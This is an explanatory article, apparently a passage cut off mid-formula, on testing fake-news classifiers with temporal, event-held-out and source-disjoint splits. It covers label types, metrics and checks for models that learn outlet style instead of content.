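# Testing News Veracity Classifiers on Later Periods, Unseen Events and Sources of Mixed Reliability

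## What a veracity classifier predicts and what a random split measures

A news veracity classifier is a program that predicts whether a news item is true or false, or whether it comes from a reliable or an unreliable outlet. Developers train it on labeled items, from which it learns patterns that distinguish the two classes. Most classifiers use text. In *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, Bozarth and Budak (2020) reviewed 23 classifiers and found that 21 used text, 11 used connections between social media users and 6 used the timing of posts.

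Published classifiers often score above 90% accuracy. Researchers usually get such a figure from a random split, in which they divide one collection of items by chance, train the classifier on the larger part and test it on the rest. What the figure means depends on what the labels describe and how the test items relate to the training items.

### Claims, articles and sources

More than 115,000 social media users shared a story claiming that a group of new Republican senators in the United States had signed a pledge to abolish food stamps in 2015. Its publisher quietly described itself as a parody site. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rated the claim "Pants on Fire", its lowest grade. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) reproduces the case.

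*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) sorts misinformation datasets by whether the labels apply to claims, articles or sources. A claim label covers a single statement, here that the senators signed the pledge. An article label covers the whole story, including any true sentences in it. A source label covers the website, and every article on the site inherits it.

PolitiFact's verdict on the food stamp claim would also serve as the verdict on the article, but the source label would depend on whose ratings were used. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, gives satire sites no reliability score, according to its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*. Verhoeven and colleagues, using another rater's categories, counted satire publishers as unreliable. The story would therefore be missing from a dataset built on NewsGuard scores but count as unreliable in theirs.

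Source-level labels are common mainly because they take little work to produce. Many learning algorithms need thousands of labelled examples, and an expert may need considerable time to check one article. By the time experts have checked enough articles, the news has changed. Nørregaard, Horne and Adali (2019), in *NELA-GT-2018*, add that fact-checkers concentrate on stories that attract a lot of attention, so datasets of checked articles over-represent popular stories. Source-level labelling takes one judgement per outlet, and the label applies immediately to each new article. It can also cover outlets that mislead by selection and slant without stating anything false. Researchers call this practice distant labelling or distant supervision.

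Labeling each article by its publisher assumes, as Verhoeven and colleagues state, that an article from a reliable publisher is more likely to be factual than one from a less reliable publisher. This assumption allows for exceptions, but training treats every copied label as correct, including the wrong ones. Wrong labels are a particular problem at outlets that publish both true and false stories. Anyone who uses source labels to study robustness must also assume that a change in the news that lowers a classifier's performance under source labels would also lower it under article labels. This is plausible, but confirming it requires article labels.

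### What a random split estimates

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, separates two quantities that a single test score tends to blur. Write f for the classifier, d for a document and y for its label. The deployment risk is the expected share of mistakes on the news the classifier will meet in use:

R_dep(f) = E[ 1 if f(d) ≠ y, otherwise 0 ], with (d, y) drawn from the news in use.

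The benchmark risk is the same expectation with (d, y) drawn from the researcher's collection. A random split estimates this risk. The two expectations agree only when the collection closely resembles the news the classifier will be used on.

Suppose a collection holds 150,000 articles from 48 outlets over 40 weeks, and the researcher sets aside a random fifth of the articles for testing. Almost every outlet, week and large event then appears in both the training and test sets. For a test article about a Senate hearing, the training data includes other reports of the hearing, other pieces from the same outlet and other stories from the same few days. The score therefore estimates accuracy on more articles from the same outlets, events and months.

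A random split gives a sound estimate of how a classifier will perform on other articles from the same collection. It suits an archivist who has labelled a random fifth of a closed archive and wants a program to label the rest. The score is not a reliable forecast for next year's news, and more careful statistics do not make it one. Five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, makes the result depend less on a single random draw, but all five test sets come from the same collection. Verma's best linear classifier had an F1 score (defined below) of 0.9905, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9883 to 0.9928. That interval describes sampling error within one dataset and does not apply to any other.

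### Two ways the news can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. To make this exact, let x stand for the features of an item, such as its words, and y for its label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of features and label. Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019), in *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack*, use the standard definition of drift between times t0 and t1: there is some x for which

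p_t0(x, y) ≠ p_t1(x, y).

The same definition also applies to two sets of outlets or two datasets instead of two dates. Because p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x), a change in either factor can change the joint distribution.

A change in p(x) is a change in the distribution of inputs. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, names such as Bakhmut and Lysychansk began to appear in many articles. Gruppi, Horne and Adali (2022), in *NELA-GT-2022*, use these names as keywords to select coverage of the war. A classifier trained on news from 2021 has seen few such articles, even if the signs that distinguish a careful report from a fabricated one have not changed. Horne and colleagues call this virtual drift, also known as covariate shift.

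A change in p(y | x) means that the correct label for the same input has changed. For example, a report that the US Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade* was false in 2021 but true after June 2022. Horne and colleagues call this real concept drift, and give the example of malicious producers starting to publish proper news, or proper outlets starting to publish fabrications. They expect changes in the inputs to be more common in news because topics, names and writing styles change constantly, but they think both kinds of change probably happen together.

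A developer's options depend on which distribution has changed. If only p(x) has changed, the old training articles are still correct examples, and the main problem is that the classifier hasn't been trained on articles like the new ones. If p(y | x) has changed, some old examples now train the classifier to give the wrong answer, and no classifier that uses only the text can be right in both periods.

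When labels come from source ratings, y can change because a rater revises an outlet's rating, even if what the outlet publishes stays the same. Verhoeven and colleagues applied ratings from October 2024 to articles from 2017 to 2022. This kept each outlet's label constant, but it meant judging old articles by the outlet's later reputation.

### The scores

Nearly all the measures in this field are calculated from a table of four counts. The counts below are Verma's, for a linear classifier on a random split of the ISOT dataset (described in the next part), with "fake" as the positive class.

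| | Predicted fake | Predicted real |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled fake | 3,536 true positives (TP) | 44 false negatives (FN) |
| Labelled real | 24 false positives (FP) | 4,162 true negatives (TN) |

In use, a false positive would suppress a legitimate article and a false negative would let a fake one through.

- Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier got right, here 7,698 of 7,766, or 99.1%.
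- Precision is the share of flagged items that are fake: TP / (TP + FP) = 0.993.
- Recall is the share of fake items that the classifier flagged: TP / (TP + FN) = 0.988.
- F1 combines the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.990. Some papers compute an F1 for each class and average them, which gives the macro-F1.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts: (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) = 0.982. It is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing.

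Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. One of Bozarth and Budak's datasets has about 37,400 fake news articles among 304,100. A program that labeled every article credible would be 88% accurate but detect no fake news. Bozarth and Budak therefore leave accuracy out. F1 depends on prevalence, the share of fake items in the test set, so Verhoeven and colleagues also report MCC, which is less sensitive to prevalence.

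The remaining two measures can't be calculated from the four counts alone. They use the score that most classifiers give each item before a threshold turns it into a verdict. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance. Average precision is calculated by lowering the threshold in steps from the highest score. At step n, recall rises from R(n−1) to R(n) at precision P(n), and average precision is the sum of (R(n) − R(n−1)) × P(n) over all steps. Verma prefers it to ROC AUC when fake items are rare. His classifier reached 0.9995 on both.

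### Datasets and raters that recur

The NELA-GT collections supply most of the evidence on outlets and on change over time. Their articles come straight from outlets' own feeds, collected twice a day, so they show what outlets published and not only what people shared. The 2018 edition has 713,534 articles from 194 outlets, with labels from eight raters. *NELA-GT-2019* (2020) covers 260 outlets, with labels from seven raters. *NELA-GT-2020* (Gruppi, Horne and Adalı, 2021) has nearly 1.8 million articles from 519 outlets, and the 2022 edition has a similar number from 361. Verhoeven and colleagues cleaned and relabelled six years of this material to make misinfo-general, a benchmark of 4.2 million articles.

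PHEME consists of Twitter conversations about nine news events, among them the Charlie Hebdo shooting and the Germanwings crash. *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) released an extended version with 6,425 threads, of which 2,402 discuss rumours: 1,067 true, 638 false and 697 unverified. Journalists grouped the rumours into stories and then judged the veracity of each story, as *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2015) describes, so threads about one rumour share a label. The task is hard for a layperson. One of the *All-in-one* researchers tried it on the five largest events and matched the journalists' verdicts on only 60–65% of stories.

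Twitter15 and Twitter16 contain 1,374 and 735 conversations of the same kind, in four classes of nearly equal size: true, false, unverified and non-rumour. The verdicts come from debunking websites such as Snopes. Neither dataset records which event a conversation belongs to, so Kochkina, Hossain and colleagues could not hold out events from either one in *Evaluating the generalisability of neural rumour verification models* (2022).

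ISOT comes from a laboratory at the University of Victoria. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) reports that it combines Reuters articles with articles from websites that PolitiFact and Wikipedia had flagged. Verma counts 21,417 real articles and 23,481 fake ones. Each article is therefore labeled by its source, and all the real articles come from one news agency.

The food stamp claim appears in LIAR, Wang's dataset of 12,836 short statements, mostly from 2007 to 2016. Each statement has one of six PolitiFact grades, from "pants-fire" to "true". The statements average 18 words, so a classifier has very little text to use. Researchers who need two classes usually split the grades between "barely-true" and "half-true".

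Most source labels come from two raters. One is Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website whose rules since January 2025 require reviewers to read at least ten headlines and five full stories per outlet. MBFC's *Methodology* describes a factuality score from 0 (best) to 10, in which failed fact-checks count for 40%, sourcing and transparency for 25% each, and one-sidedness for 10%. Scores from 4.5 to 6.4 are rated "Mixed". MBFC's *About This Data* lists 2,749 outlets as mixed, compared with 855 as low and 510 as very low.

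NewsGuard's journalists rate sites on nine pass-or-fail criteria worth 100 points in total, and NewsGuard describes sites that score below 60 as unreliable. The criterion worth the most, at 22 points, is that a site does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level. Gathering and presenting information responsibly is worth 18. A site that failed both of these criteria but passed the other seven would score 60 and be rated "Credible with Exceptions".

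Both ratings grade an outlet's conduct and do not estimate how many of its articles are false. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) tells researchers to use its data only at the source level. Researchers also differ in how they turn ratings into classes. Horne and colleagues drew their mainstream outlets from those with a NewsGuard score above 90, and their unreliable ones from those that NewsGuard or a second list, Open Sources, had marked for false or conspiratorial content, which leaves out the outlets in between. Verhoeven and colleagues put MBFC's questionable, conspiracy and satire publishers in one class and all others in the other. Anyone comparing two classifier scores should check how each study defined its classes as well as whose ratings it used.

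### Which test for which use

A classifier should be tested on whatever will be new to it in use, with that material kept out of training. If it will run for months or years without retraining, the new material is later articles, and the appropriate test is a temporal split. Bozarth and Budak drew ten random dates within each of their datasets and, for each date, trained on articles from before it and tested on articles from after it.

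A newsroom that wants help with breaking stories needs a classifier that works on new events, so the classifier needs a leave-one-event-out test. On PHEME, this means training on eight events, testing on the ninth, and repeating until each event has been used for testing. A temporal split is a poor substitute because long-running stories continue across the cut-off date.

A platform that expects links to websites nobody has rated needs a source-disjoint split, in which no website appears in both the training and test data. Bozarth and Budak trained on a random 90% of web domains, tested on the other 10%, and repeated the draw ten times. Dates and events still overlap in this design, and outlets overlap in a temporal split, so a platform worried about unknown outlets during a breaking story has to withhold the test outlets, dates and events from training together.

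Testing a classifier on outlets that publish both true and false stories requires article-level labels, not just a different way of splitting the data, because a source-level label is the same for every story from an outlet.

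## Checking whether the classifier has learned the source instead of the story

In September 2018 the *Daily Mail* reported that Roy Moore, a defeated US Senate candidate, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. The report was sound and closely resembled coverage on reliable sites such as the BBC's. But Media Bias/Fact Check gave the *Daily Mail* a low rating for factual reporting, so a dataset that labels articles by source marks this one as unreliable. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives this as an example of a wrong label. A classifier could reproduce the label only by recognising the newspaper, because nothing in the story suggests that it is unreliable.

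An outlet's house style is a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset without bearing on whether the story is true. A classifier that relies on house style will score well on any test set that contains the same outlets, whether the tester splits the articles at random, by date or by event. A tester should therefore look for this shortcut first. Most of the checks need no new data and little computing. Verma ran his whole series of linear classifiers on the ISOT dataset in about twelve minutes on one processor.

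### Looking for giveaways in the dataset

The quickest check is to train a classifier on the metadata alone. In ISOT, the subject field is "politicsNews" or "worldnews" for real articles and one of six other values for fake ones. A classifier given only this field scored an F1 of 1.000. Any classifier that receives the field along with the text can ignore the text, so its score doesn't show whether it can identify fake news from the text. Dates can also reveal the label, since 2,926 of the fake articles fall outside the period that the real articles cover.

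Duplicates are a form of leakage, which means that training includes test items or information that would not be available in real use. The tester has to remove them before splitting the data, because a random split would otherwise put copies in both the training and test sets. Cleaning the text first helps, since two copies may differ only in spacing or in a dateline. ISOT has 6,251 duplicate article bodies, nearly all in the fake class. With the duplicates left in, 1,739 of 8,978 test articles (19.4%) also appeared word for word in the training set. Verma matched only exact copies, so the real overlap is probably higher. Similarly, Verhoeven and colleagues found that about 22% of the 6.7 million articles they relabelled for misinfo-general were duplicates.

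Reuters reports usually open with a city and the agency's name in brackets. The name appears in 99.2% of ISOT's real articles and 0.04% of its fake ones. Verma deleted these datelines and every other mention of the agency from both classes. Web addresses, Twitter handles and an outlet's references to itself also need to be removed. Verhoeven and colleagues replaced them with neutral placeholders.

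The table gives Verma's results for logistic regression, a simple classifier that assigns each word a weight and adds the weights up.

| What the classifier received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.000 |
| Title and body, uncleaned | 0.9935 |
| Title and body, duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Title and body, agency name removed | 0.9886 |
| Title and body, both removed | 0.9814 |
| Both removed, only 543 training articles | 0.9334 |
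| Both removed, 1,000 strongest words deleted | 0.9263 |

The classifier scored 0.9935 without the subject field. Also removing the duplicates and the agency name lowered F1 by only 1.21 points. Copies made up a fifth of the test set, but removing them had little effect because the classifier was also right about nearly all the articles it had not seen. A small drop after cleaning therefore doesn't show that the original dataset was clean.

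The next check is to retrain the classifier on much less data, as in the last two rows of the table. Verma first cut the training set to 543 articles, 2% of its full size, and F1 was still 0.933. With 135 articles it was 0.680. If a few hundred examples are enough for a score this high, the classes probably differ in surface features of the text. The check is most informative with a simple classifier, because a large pretrained model may learn even a difficult task from few examples.

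He then ranked the words by weight, deleted the strongest and retrained. F1 fell to 0.960 without the top 100 words and to 0.926 without the top 1,000. The strongest signs of a real article included "said" and the names of weekdays, which agency reports habitually use. The strongest signs of a fake one included "video", "featured image" and "getty images", which come from the way websites embed and credit pictures.

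A dataset also looks easier than the task when a simple model nearly matches a sophisticated one and the words that predict unreliability have nothing to do with whether a story is true. On FakeNewsNet, a collection built from fact-checking websites, Zhou and colleagues reached about 78% accuracy with logistic regression on the words of the titles, and 81% with BERT, a pretrained language model that was also given the articles' text. Most of the words that pointed to an unreliable story were celebrity names, because the fact-checkers had concentrated on celebrity gossip. On r/Fakeddit, a dataset of Reddit posts, the simple model reached 86.9%, against a published 86.4% for BERT.

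### Why cleaning does not solve the problem

Verma explains the failure of cleaning by dividing each article d into two parts, d = (s, c). The part c is content that bears on whether the story is true. The part s is the publisher's signature: its phrasing, formatting and editing habits. Mutual information, written I(s; y), measures how much knowing s reveals about the label y. In ISOT one news agency supplies all the real articles and other publishers supply all the fake ones, so

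I(s; y) in the dataset ≫ I(s; y) in the news the classifier will meet.

No publisher in ISOT appears in both classes, so a rule based on s and a rule based on c can fit the training labels equally well, and nothing in training favors c. The classifier will tend to learn whichever is easier to extract, which is usually style. Adding articles from the same publishers or using a more powerful model does not change this. DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model, raised F1 on the random split to 0.9993, but its performance dropped more than the linear classifier's when the topics changed.

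Deleting giveaways removes only small parts of s. Bozarth and Budak deleted some 4,100 outlet names and related phrases from their articles, and two of their three text-only classifiers still did much worse on new outlets. They point out that the *New York Times* customarily refers to the US president as "Mr.", which no list of outlet names would catch. Bylines, attribution lines and requests for donations remained in misinfo-general after cleaning. A tester could keep deleting such things almost indefinitely, but the text would look less and less like the news the classifier has to read.

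Adding outlets helps more, because each outlet's house style then predicts the label less well. Verhoeven and colleagues tested this by training on only the most prolific publisher in each MBFC category. Although the training sets still held hundreds of thousands of articles, the gap in Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between familiar and unseen publishers grew from 0.1 to 0.5. It shrank again as they added publishers. ISOT has this weakness in its most severe form, because all its real news comes from one source. Verma proposes collecting true and false stories from the same publisher, for instance by using articles that an outlet later retracted or corrected.

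### Training a model to name the source

After cleaning, the tester can measure how well the model can still identify publishers by training it again with outlet names in place of the reliability labels. Verhoeven and colleagues did this on misinfo-general and got an average MCC of 0.18, against 0.46 for the reliability labels. F1 was 0.14 when they weighted outlets by their number of articles and 0.04 when every outlet counted equally, so the model could recognise only the most prolific outlets. They conclude that recognising publishers cannot entirely explain the model's performance on reliability.

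That conclusion is reasonable, but despite the low score, the model may still rely a good deal on house style. Identifying one outlet out of hundreds is much harder than sorting articles into two classes. A model might confuse two conspiracy sites and still put articles from both in the right class based on their style. Verhoeven and colleagues also froze most of the model's weights, and a fully trained model might identify more outlets.

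Zhou and colleagues took articles from NELA-GT-2018, kept two classes, and shuffled the labels among the sites at random. All the articles from a site still shared a label, but the label was no longer related to reliability. Because the classes were equal in size, a model could beat 50% accuracy only by recognising sites. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model related to BERT, reached 95.0%. The table compares accuracy in percent under three conditions.

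| Model and input | Random split, true labels | Random split, shuffled site labels | Unseen sites, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, titles | 77.5 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa, titles | 85.2 | 74.4 | 70.4 |
| RoBERTa, titles and articles | 96.9 | 95.0 | 80.4 |

Zhou and colleagues infer that the models memorise sites instead of doing the real task. The shuffled-label results show that RoBERTa can memorise sites well enough to score about as high as it does on the random split, but not that it relies only on sites when the labels are real. The last column suggests that it uses both sites and other information, because accuracy on unseen sites was 16.5 points lower than on the random split but still well above 50%.

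Shuffling labels article by article is a different check, which looks for errors in the testing code. When Verma did this, his classifier scored an AUC of 0.497, about chance, as it should. A score clearly above 0.5 would have meant that the program was using test answers in training.

### Building a source-disjoint split

Building a source-disjoint split, which keeps the test outlets out of training, takes more care than dividing a list of web addresses.

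1. Decide what counts as one source. Map each web address to its publisher, merge different addresses of the same publisher, and drop aggregators, which reprint other outlets' work. Verhoeven and colleagues ended up with 488 publishers after doing this.
2. Remove duplicates across the whole collection. Otherwise an agency report that two newspapers printed can sit on both sides of the split.
3. Divide the outlets, then let every article follow its outlet. *TRACE* (2025), a system that scores the reliability of web text, assigns 80% of sources to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. Draw separately from the reliable and unreliable outlets so that each part contains enough of both.
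4. Keep the validation outlets separate from the training outlets as well. Developers use validation data to choose between versions of a classifier, and familiar outlets would favour the version that memorised them best.
5. Limit the number of articles per outlet, or one large site may decide the result. Horne, Gruppi and Adalı (2020), in *Do All Good Actors Look The Same?*, drew 1,000 articles from each.
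6. Build the vocabulary and any word statistics from the training outlets only.
7. Repeat the draw many times and report the spread as well as the average.
8. Compare the score with that of a program that always gives the same answer.

*TRACE* adopts its split so that the model learns from content and not from the identity of sources. The split can't guarantee this, because the training articles still carry their outlets' labels and the model can still learn house styles from them. It does stop the model from raising its score by recognising a particular outlet.

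Skipping the last step can make a failed model look robust. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2026) compared a text-only model with a hybrid that also received each article's genre, topic and persuasion techniques. On the source split, the text-only model had an accuracy of 20.54% and an F1 of 0, while the hybrid reached 79.45% and 88.37%. The paper concludes that the added features make the model more robust to new sources. But on the random split the text-only model scored 79.45% and 88.54%, the same as a program that called every article propaganda would score if 79.45% of them were. A program that called none of them propaganda would have an accuracy of 20.54%. The hybrid did not beat calling every article propaganda on any of the four splits, so the results give no good evidence that it can tell the two kinds of outlet apart.

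Some datasets do not allow a source-disjoint split. All of ISOT's real articles come from Reuters, so withholding that source would leave no real articles for training. The public version of ISOT also lacks the names of the publishers of its fake articles.

### What happens on unseen outlets

In an early comparison, Bozarth and Budak asked research teams for their code and obtained five classifiers that they could run. Three used only text, one tracked which users shared which articles, and one combined text with the timing of posts and the links between users. The datasets were NELA-GT-2018 and Election-2016, which contains articles that Twitter users had shared in posts about Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton. Bozarth and Budak evaluated each classifier with a five-fold random split, a forecast test on later articles and a test on unseen web domains. Only Election-2016 had social media data,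 so they could test only the text classifiers on NELA-GT-2018.

One text classifier relied on n-grams, which are single words and short word sequences. Its AUC on NELA-GT fell from 0.97 on the random split to 0.72 on unseen domains. A second classifier used measures of style, emotion and complexity, such as punctuation, pronouns and word length. Its AUC on Election-2016 was 0.80 on the random split, 0.82 on later articles and 0.73 on unseen domains. Bozarth and Budak suggest that measures of style depend less on the quirks of particular sites than n-grams do.

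The style-based classifier lost fewer points, but the two drops come from different datasets and end at almost the same score. Scores on a random split are also higher for NELA-GT, where the third text classifier reached 0.96, compared with 0.78 on Election-2016. Bozarth and Budak attribute this to subject matter, since reliable and unreliable articles about the same two candidates are more alike. The number of articles per outlet may matter too. The median was about 1,120 in NELA-GT and 13 in Election-2016, so a classifier had far more chance to learn each outlet's habits in NELA-GT. A small generalisation gap may simply mean that the classifier had less to gain from memorising outlets.

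Outlets leave identifiable patterns in the HTML code of their web pages as well as in their text. Bozarth and Budak set aside another classifier, which used this code, because its AUC fell from 0.92 on the training domains to 0.69 on new ones.

The 2019 study by Horne and colleagues found a smaller average drop. Each of its two tasks used 16 mainstream outlets, with 16 unreliable outlets in one task and 16 strongly biased outlets in the other. In each of 50 trials, the researchers left out ten outlets at random, trained on two weeks of articles from the other 22 and tested on the ten. The features mainly described style, complexity and emotion. On average, AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.86 for mainstream against unreliable outlets and from 0.87 to 0.81 for mainstream against biased ones.

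The individual results behind those averages range from about 0.40, which is worse than guessing, to 1.0. One reason is that a random draw could take one mainstream and nine unreliable outlets for testing, leaving 15 mainstream and seven unreliable ones for training. Some outlets also published few articles in a given week, and outlets within a class differ from one another. A single draw of ten outlets could therefore have made the classifier look either perfect or useless. The averages may also overstate performance, because the study used only outlets from the extremes of the ratings.

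Zhou and colleagues saw the same instability with a much larger model. Over five draws of unseen sites, RoBERTa's accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.9 points, with the best run above 90% and the worst below 60%. They suspected that a new site is easy to classify when it resembles a training site with the same label. For each test site they computed

similarity score = (distance to the nearest training site with the opposite label) / (distance to the nearest training site with the same label).

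A high score means that the closest match in the training data has the correct label. Using one measure of distance, the ten sites that RoBERTa classified best had an average score of 11.59, compared with 5.79 for the ten it classified worst. Three other measures gave the same pattern. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is partly circular because the distances come from RoBERTa's own representation of the articles. Training brings articles with the same label closer together in that representation, so a site that the model classifies correctly will tend to lie near others in its class. Distances from a model that had never seen the labels would be a better test.

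Platforms often want a verdict on a whole site, which they can get by taking the majority of the classifier's verdicts on its articles. This raised RoBERTa's accuracy on unseen sites from 80.4% to 85.1%. The gain is smaller than it looks because always giving the more common answer scored 69.3% for sites but only 50% for articles. Accuracy was also lower for sites with fewer than 100 articles, and new sites usually have fewer than that.

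### Outlets from another country

Horne, Gruppi and Adalı tested whether a classifier trained on reliable news from the United States would recognise reliable news from the United Kingdom, and the reverse. They used five reliable American outlets, five reliable British outlets and five unreliable outlets from any country. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to use features of style and content to separate one country's reliable outlets from the unreliable ones.

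The American version had an accuracy of 0.904 on new articles from familiar outlets, 0.665 on unseen outlets and 0.488 on the British articles. According to the paper, all the articles in the country test came from reliable outlets, so the classifier called about half of the British ones unreliable. Training on British outlets and testing on American ones gave an accuracy of 0.784. The researchers suspect that the British-trained model transferred better because its decisions depended more evenly on the features.

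A classifier that did well on unseen outlets from one country did not necessarily do well on news from another. When the researchers trained a support vector machine, another standard classifier, on numerical summaries of British news documents, its score fell only from 0.884 to 0.857 on unseen outlets, but it scored 0.532 on American news. These figures are rough. Each comparison used ten outlets, so leaving out 20% meant testing on two, and the random forest's results for unseen American and unreliable outlets had a standard deviation of 0.21. The five unreliable outlets also included at least two American ones, Infowars and True Pundit, and no known British ones, so the British and American tests were not equivalent.

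### Which outlets the errors fall on

An average score can hide poor performance on one kind of outlet. In the US–UK study, classifiers tested on unseen outlets mislabelled unreliable ones as reliable more often than the reverse. The unreliable outlets varied more in writing style, perhaps because many have no style guide or copy editors. Because of this variation, training a classifier on five unreliable outlets does little to help it recognise a sixth.

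False positives matter most to credible publishers, since a platform may hide their articles or withhold advertising. Bozarth and Budak compared false-positive rates on unseen domains in Election-2016. All five classifiers flagged articles from credible conservative outlets more often than articles from credible liberal ones. The difference remained statistically significant for all but the style-based classifier after correction for multiple comparisons. All but the classifier based on sharing alone also flagged small credible sites more often than large ones. Two flagged credible sites no more than three years old more often than older ones.

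The classifier with the best F1, 0.42, used only the record of who shared what. It also had the largest political gap, with a false-positive rate 40 percentage points higher for conservative outlets than for liberal ones. The style-based classifier had an F1 of 0.39 and a gap of 10 points. For a platform that acts on the verdicts, this large reduction in uneven treatment is worth the 0.03 loss in F1.

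It isn't clear how much of the political gap is error. Bozarth and Budak note that the training data held few liberal fake news sites, which could teach a classifier to treat conservative language as a sign of fake news. They also cite research finding that some traditional conservative outlets repeated false claims from fake news sites. If so, some of the flagged articles were misleading and their source-level labels were wrong. Checking a sample of the flagged articles by hand would distinguish between the two explanations.

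Verhoeven and colleagues have since found a similar pattern in a much larger collection. Their statistical model put typical accuracy at 92.9% for reliable publishers in the political centre, 86.2% for those on the left and 79.0% for those on the right. Accuracy was also lower for publishers with few training articles, which fits the earlier result for small sites. The two studies are not fully independent, because both took their reliability labels and political categories from MBFC.

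### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers rely on suspected shortcuts such as sentiment, style and topic, a check that can be used when a dataset does not record the outlet. To test sentiment, for example, they might train a classifier mostly on negative false items and positive true ones, then test it with the pairing reversed. They also trained a control classifier on a random set of the same size. Reversing sentiment cut the accuracy of DeBERTa, another pretrained language model, from 89.7% to 31.0% on PHEME and from 96.1% to 90.2% on a dataset about vaccines. The effects varied widely across 16 datasets, and accuracy rose in a few cases. The reversal can reveal that a classifier relies on tone, but it is a deliberate worst case and doesn't predict accuracy on real news, where the link between tone and truth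 is unlikely to reverse completely.

A classifier's performance may also fall on unseen outlets because of the labels. *FrenchNews-7* (2026) tested a classifier that sorts French articles by newspaper section rather than by veracity. On four outlets absent from training, it found only 51.7% of the articles that the publishers had filed under economics. People who sorted 40 of those articles without seeing the publisher's choice agreed with it in 22 cases, or 55%. Much of the apparent failure therefore seems to come from how the outlets file their articles. To run the same check on a veracity classifier, testers can have people judge a sample of articles from the withheld outlets without seeing the outlet's name or rating.

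Horne, Gruppi and Adalı called for features from outside the article, such as the behaviour of sources. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) has since reported that network information improves the detection of unreliable web domains. Its test set holds 1,222 domains, 171 of them unreliable. A new site may have few connections for such a method to use, so a platform judging sites on their first day may still have to rely on the text or on human review.

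## Testing on later periods

A source-disjoint split shows how well a classifier performs on new outlets, but its training and test articles usually come from the same months. A temporal split tests the classifier only on articles published after those it was trained on, so the score estimates how well a classifier trained today would do on news from next month or next year. In published results, some classifiers lose only a few hundredths of AUC in nine months, while others do no better than guessing. Much of this variation comes from differences in how the tests were designed.

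### Choosing the dates

The simplest design sorts the items by date, then trains on the earlier ones and tests on the later ones. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, trained on the earliest 70% of social media posts, validated on the next 10% and tested on the latest 20%. *Variety Is the Spice of Life* (2025) defines its task so that the classifier judges only articles later than everything in its training data.

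The result of a test with a single cut-off depends on what is in the news afterwards. Matos, Lima and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts*, collected transcripts of 538 videos in which Jair Bolsonaro, then president of Brazil, made false claims, and trained classifiers to find the passages containing those claims. They trained on six months of data, tested on the next month, then moved both periods forward by a month and repeated the test through his four-year term. The monthly macro-F1 ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, so a test with one cut-off could have made the classifiers look either useful or poor.

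This design is called a rolling window. In a second version, Matos and colleagues kept all the earlier months, so the training period grew with each step. A fixed training period makes scores for different months easier to compare, while a growing one is closer to what a developer who keeps all past data would do. Using several random cut-offs, such as the ten that Bozarth and Budak drew for each dataset, takes less work and also avoids depending on one date. But later cut-offs leave more articles for training and fewer for testing, so the tester should fix the length of both periods.

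To measure how quickly a classifier's performance declines, the tester trains it once and tests it on a series of later periods. Stepanova and Ross (2023), in *Temporal Generalizability in Multimodal Misinformation Detection*, used five test periods of about five months each, because whoever runs a classifier needs to know how soon to retrain it. The periods varied in size, each containing between 2.5% and 14% of the posts in the dataset. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) avoids this variation by dividing the same collection of Reddit posts into calendar windows and sampling each window down to the size of the smallest.

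A gap between the training and test periods is often useful. Stories run for days or weeks, so a report from 1 March may be nearly identical to one from 28 February. Labels also take time to arrive, so a developer who trains a classifier on 1 March may not yet have verdicts on stories from late February. The gap should be at least as long as that delay. The validation period can fill it, as it did for Stepanova and Ross, whose first test period began about five months after the training data ended. A gap much longer than the labelling delay in real use will make the classifier look worse than it would be in practice.

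The tester should keep only outlets that published throughout both periods, because the classifier's errors on a website that first appears in the later period will look like ageing. The tester should also take the same number of articles from each outlet in each period, since a prolific outlet's share of the news can change from week to week.

A classifier may score low in a later month only because that month's articles were hard to classify, even if they come from the same outlets. To account for this, researchers can train a second classifier on the same amount of data from just before the test month and run both classifiers on the same articles. The difference between their scores shows how much the older training data lowered the first classifier's score. A newer dataset alone can't provide this comparison. For example, COVID-RV, a set of rumours about the pandemic, differs from older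 rumour datasets in subject as well as date.

### Keeping the future out of the training data

A story can have three dates: when it was published, when someone first shared it and when a fact-checker gave a verdict. The tester should sort the test items by the date when the classifier would have had to judge them. For a newsroom this is usually the publication date, and for a social media platform it is the first share. The date of the fact-check matters for training. If Snopes gave its verdict in April, a classifier trained in March could not have used that label, even for a story from February. A strict temporal split therefore includes a training item only if both the story and its label existed by the cut-off. The same rule applies to source ratings. The 2024 ratings in misinfo-general, for example, were not available when its articles appeared.

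Data from social media are harder to cut off because an old article goes on collecting reposts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Fake News Detection*, explain how these reposts leak the future into training. Many classifiers use a network in which two articles are linked if the same people reposted both. Let E be a table with a row for each user and a column for each article, in which each entry counts that user's reposts of that article. The strengths of the links are then

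A = EᵀE,

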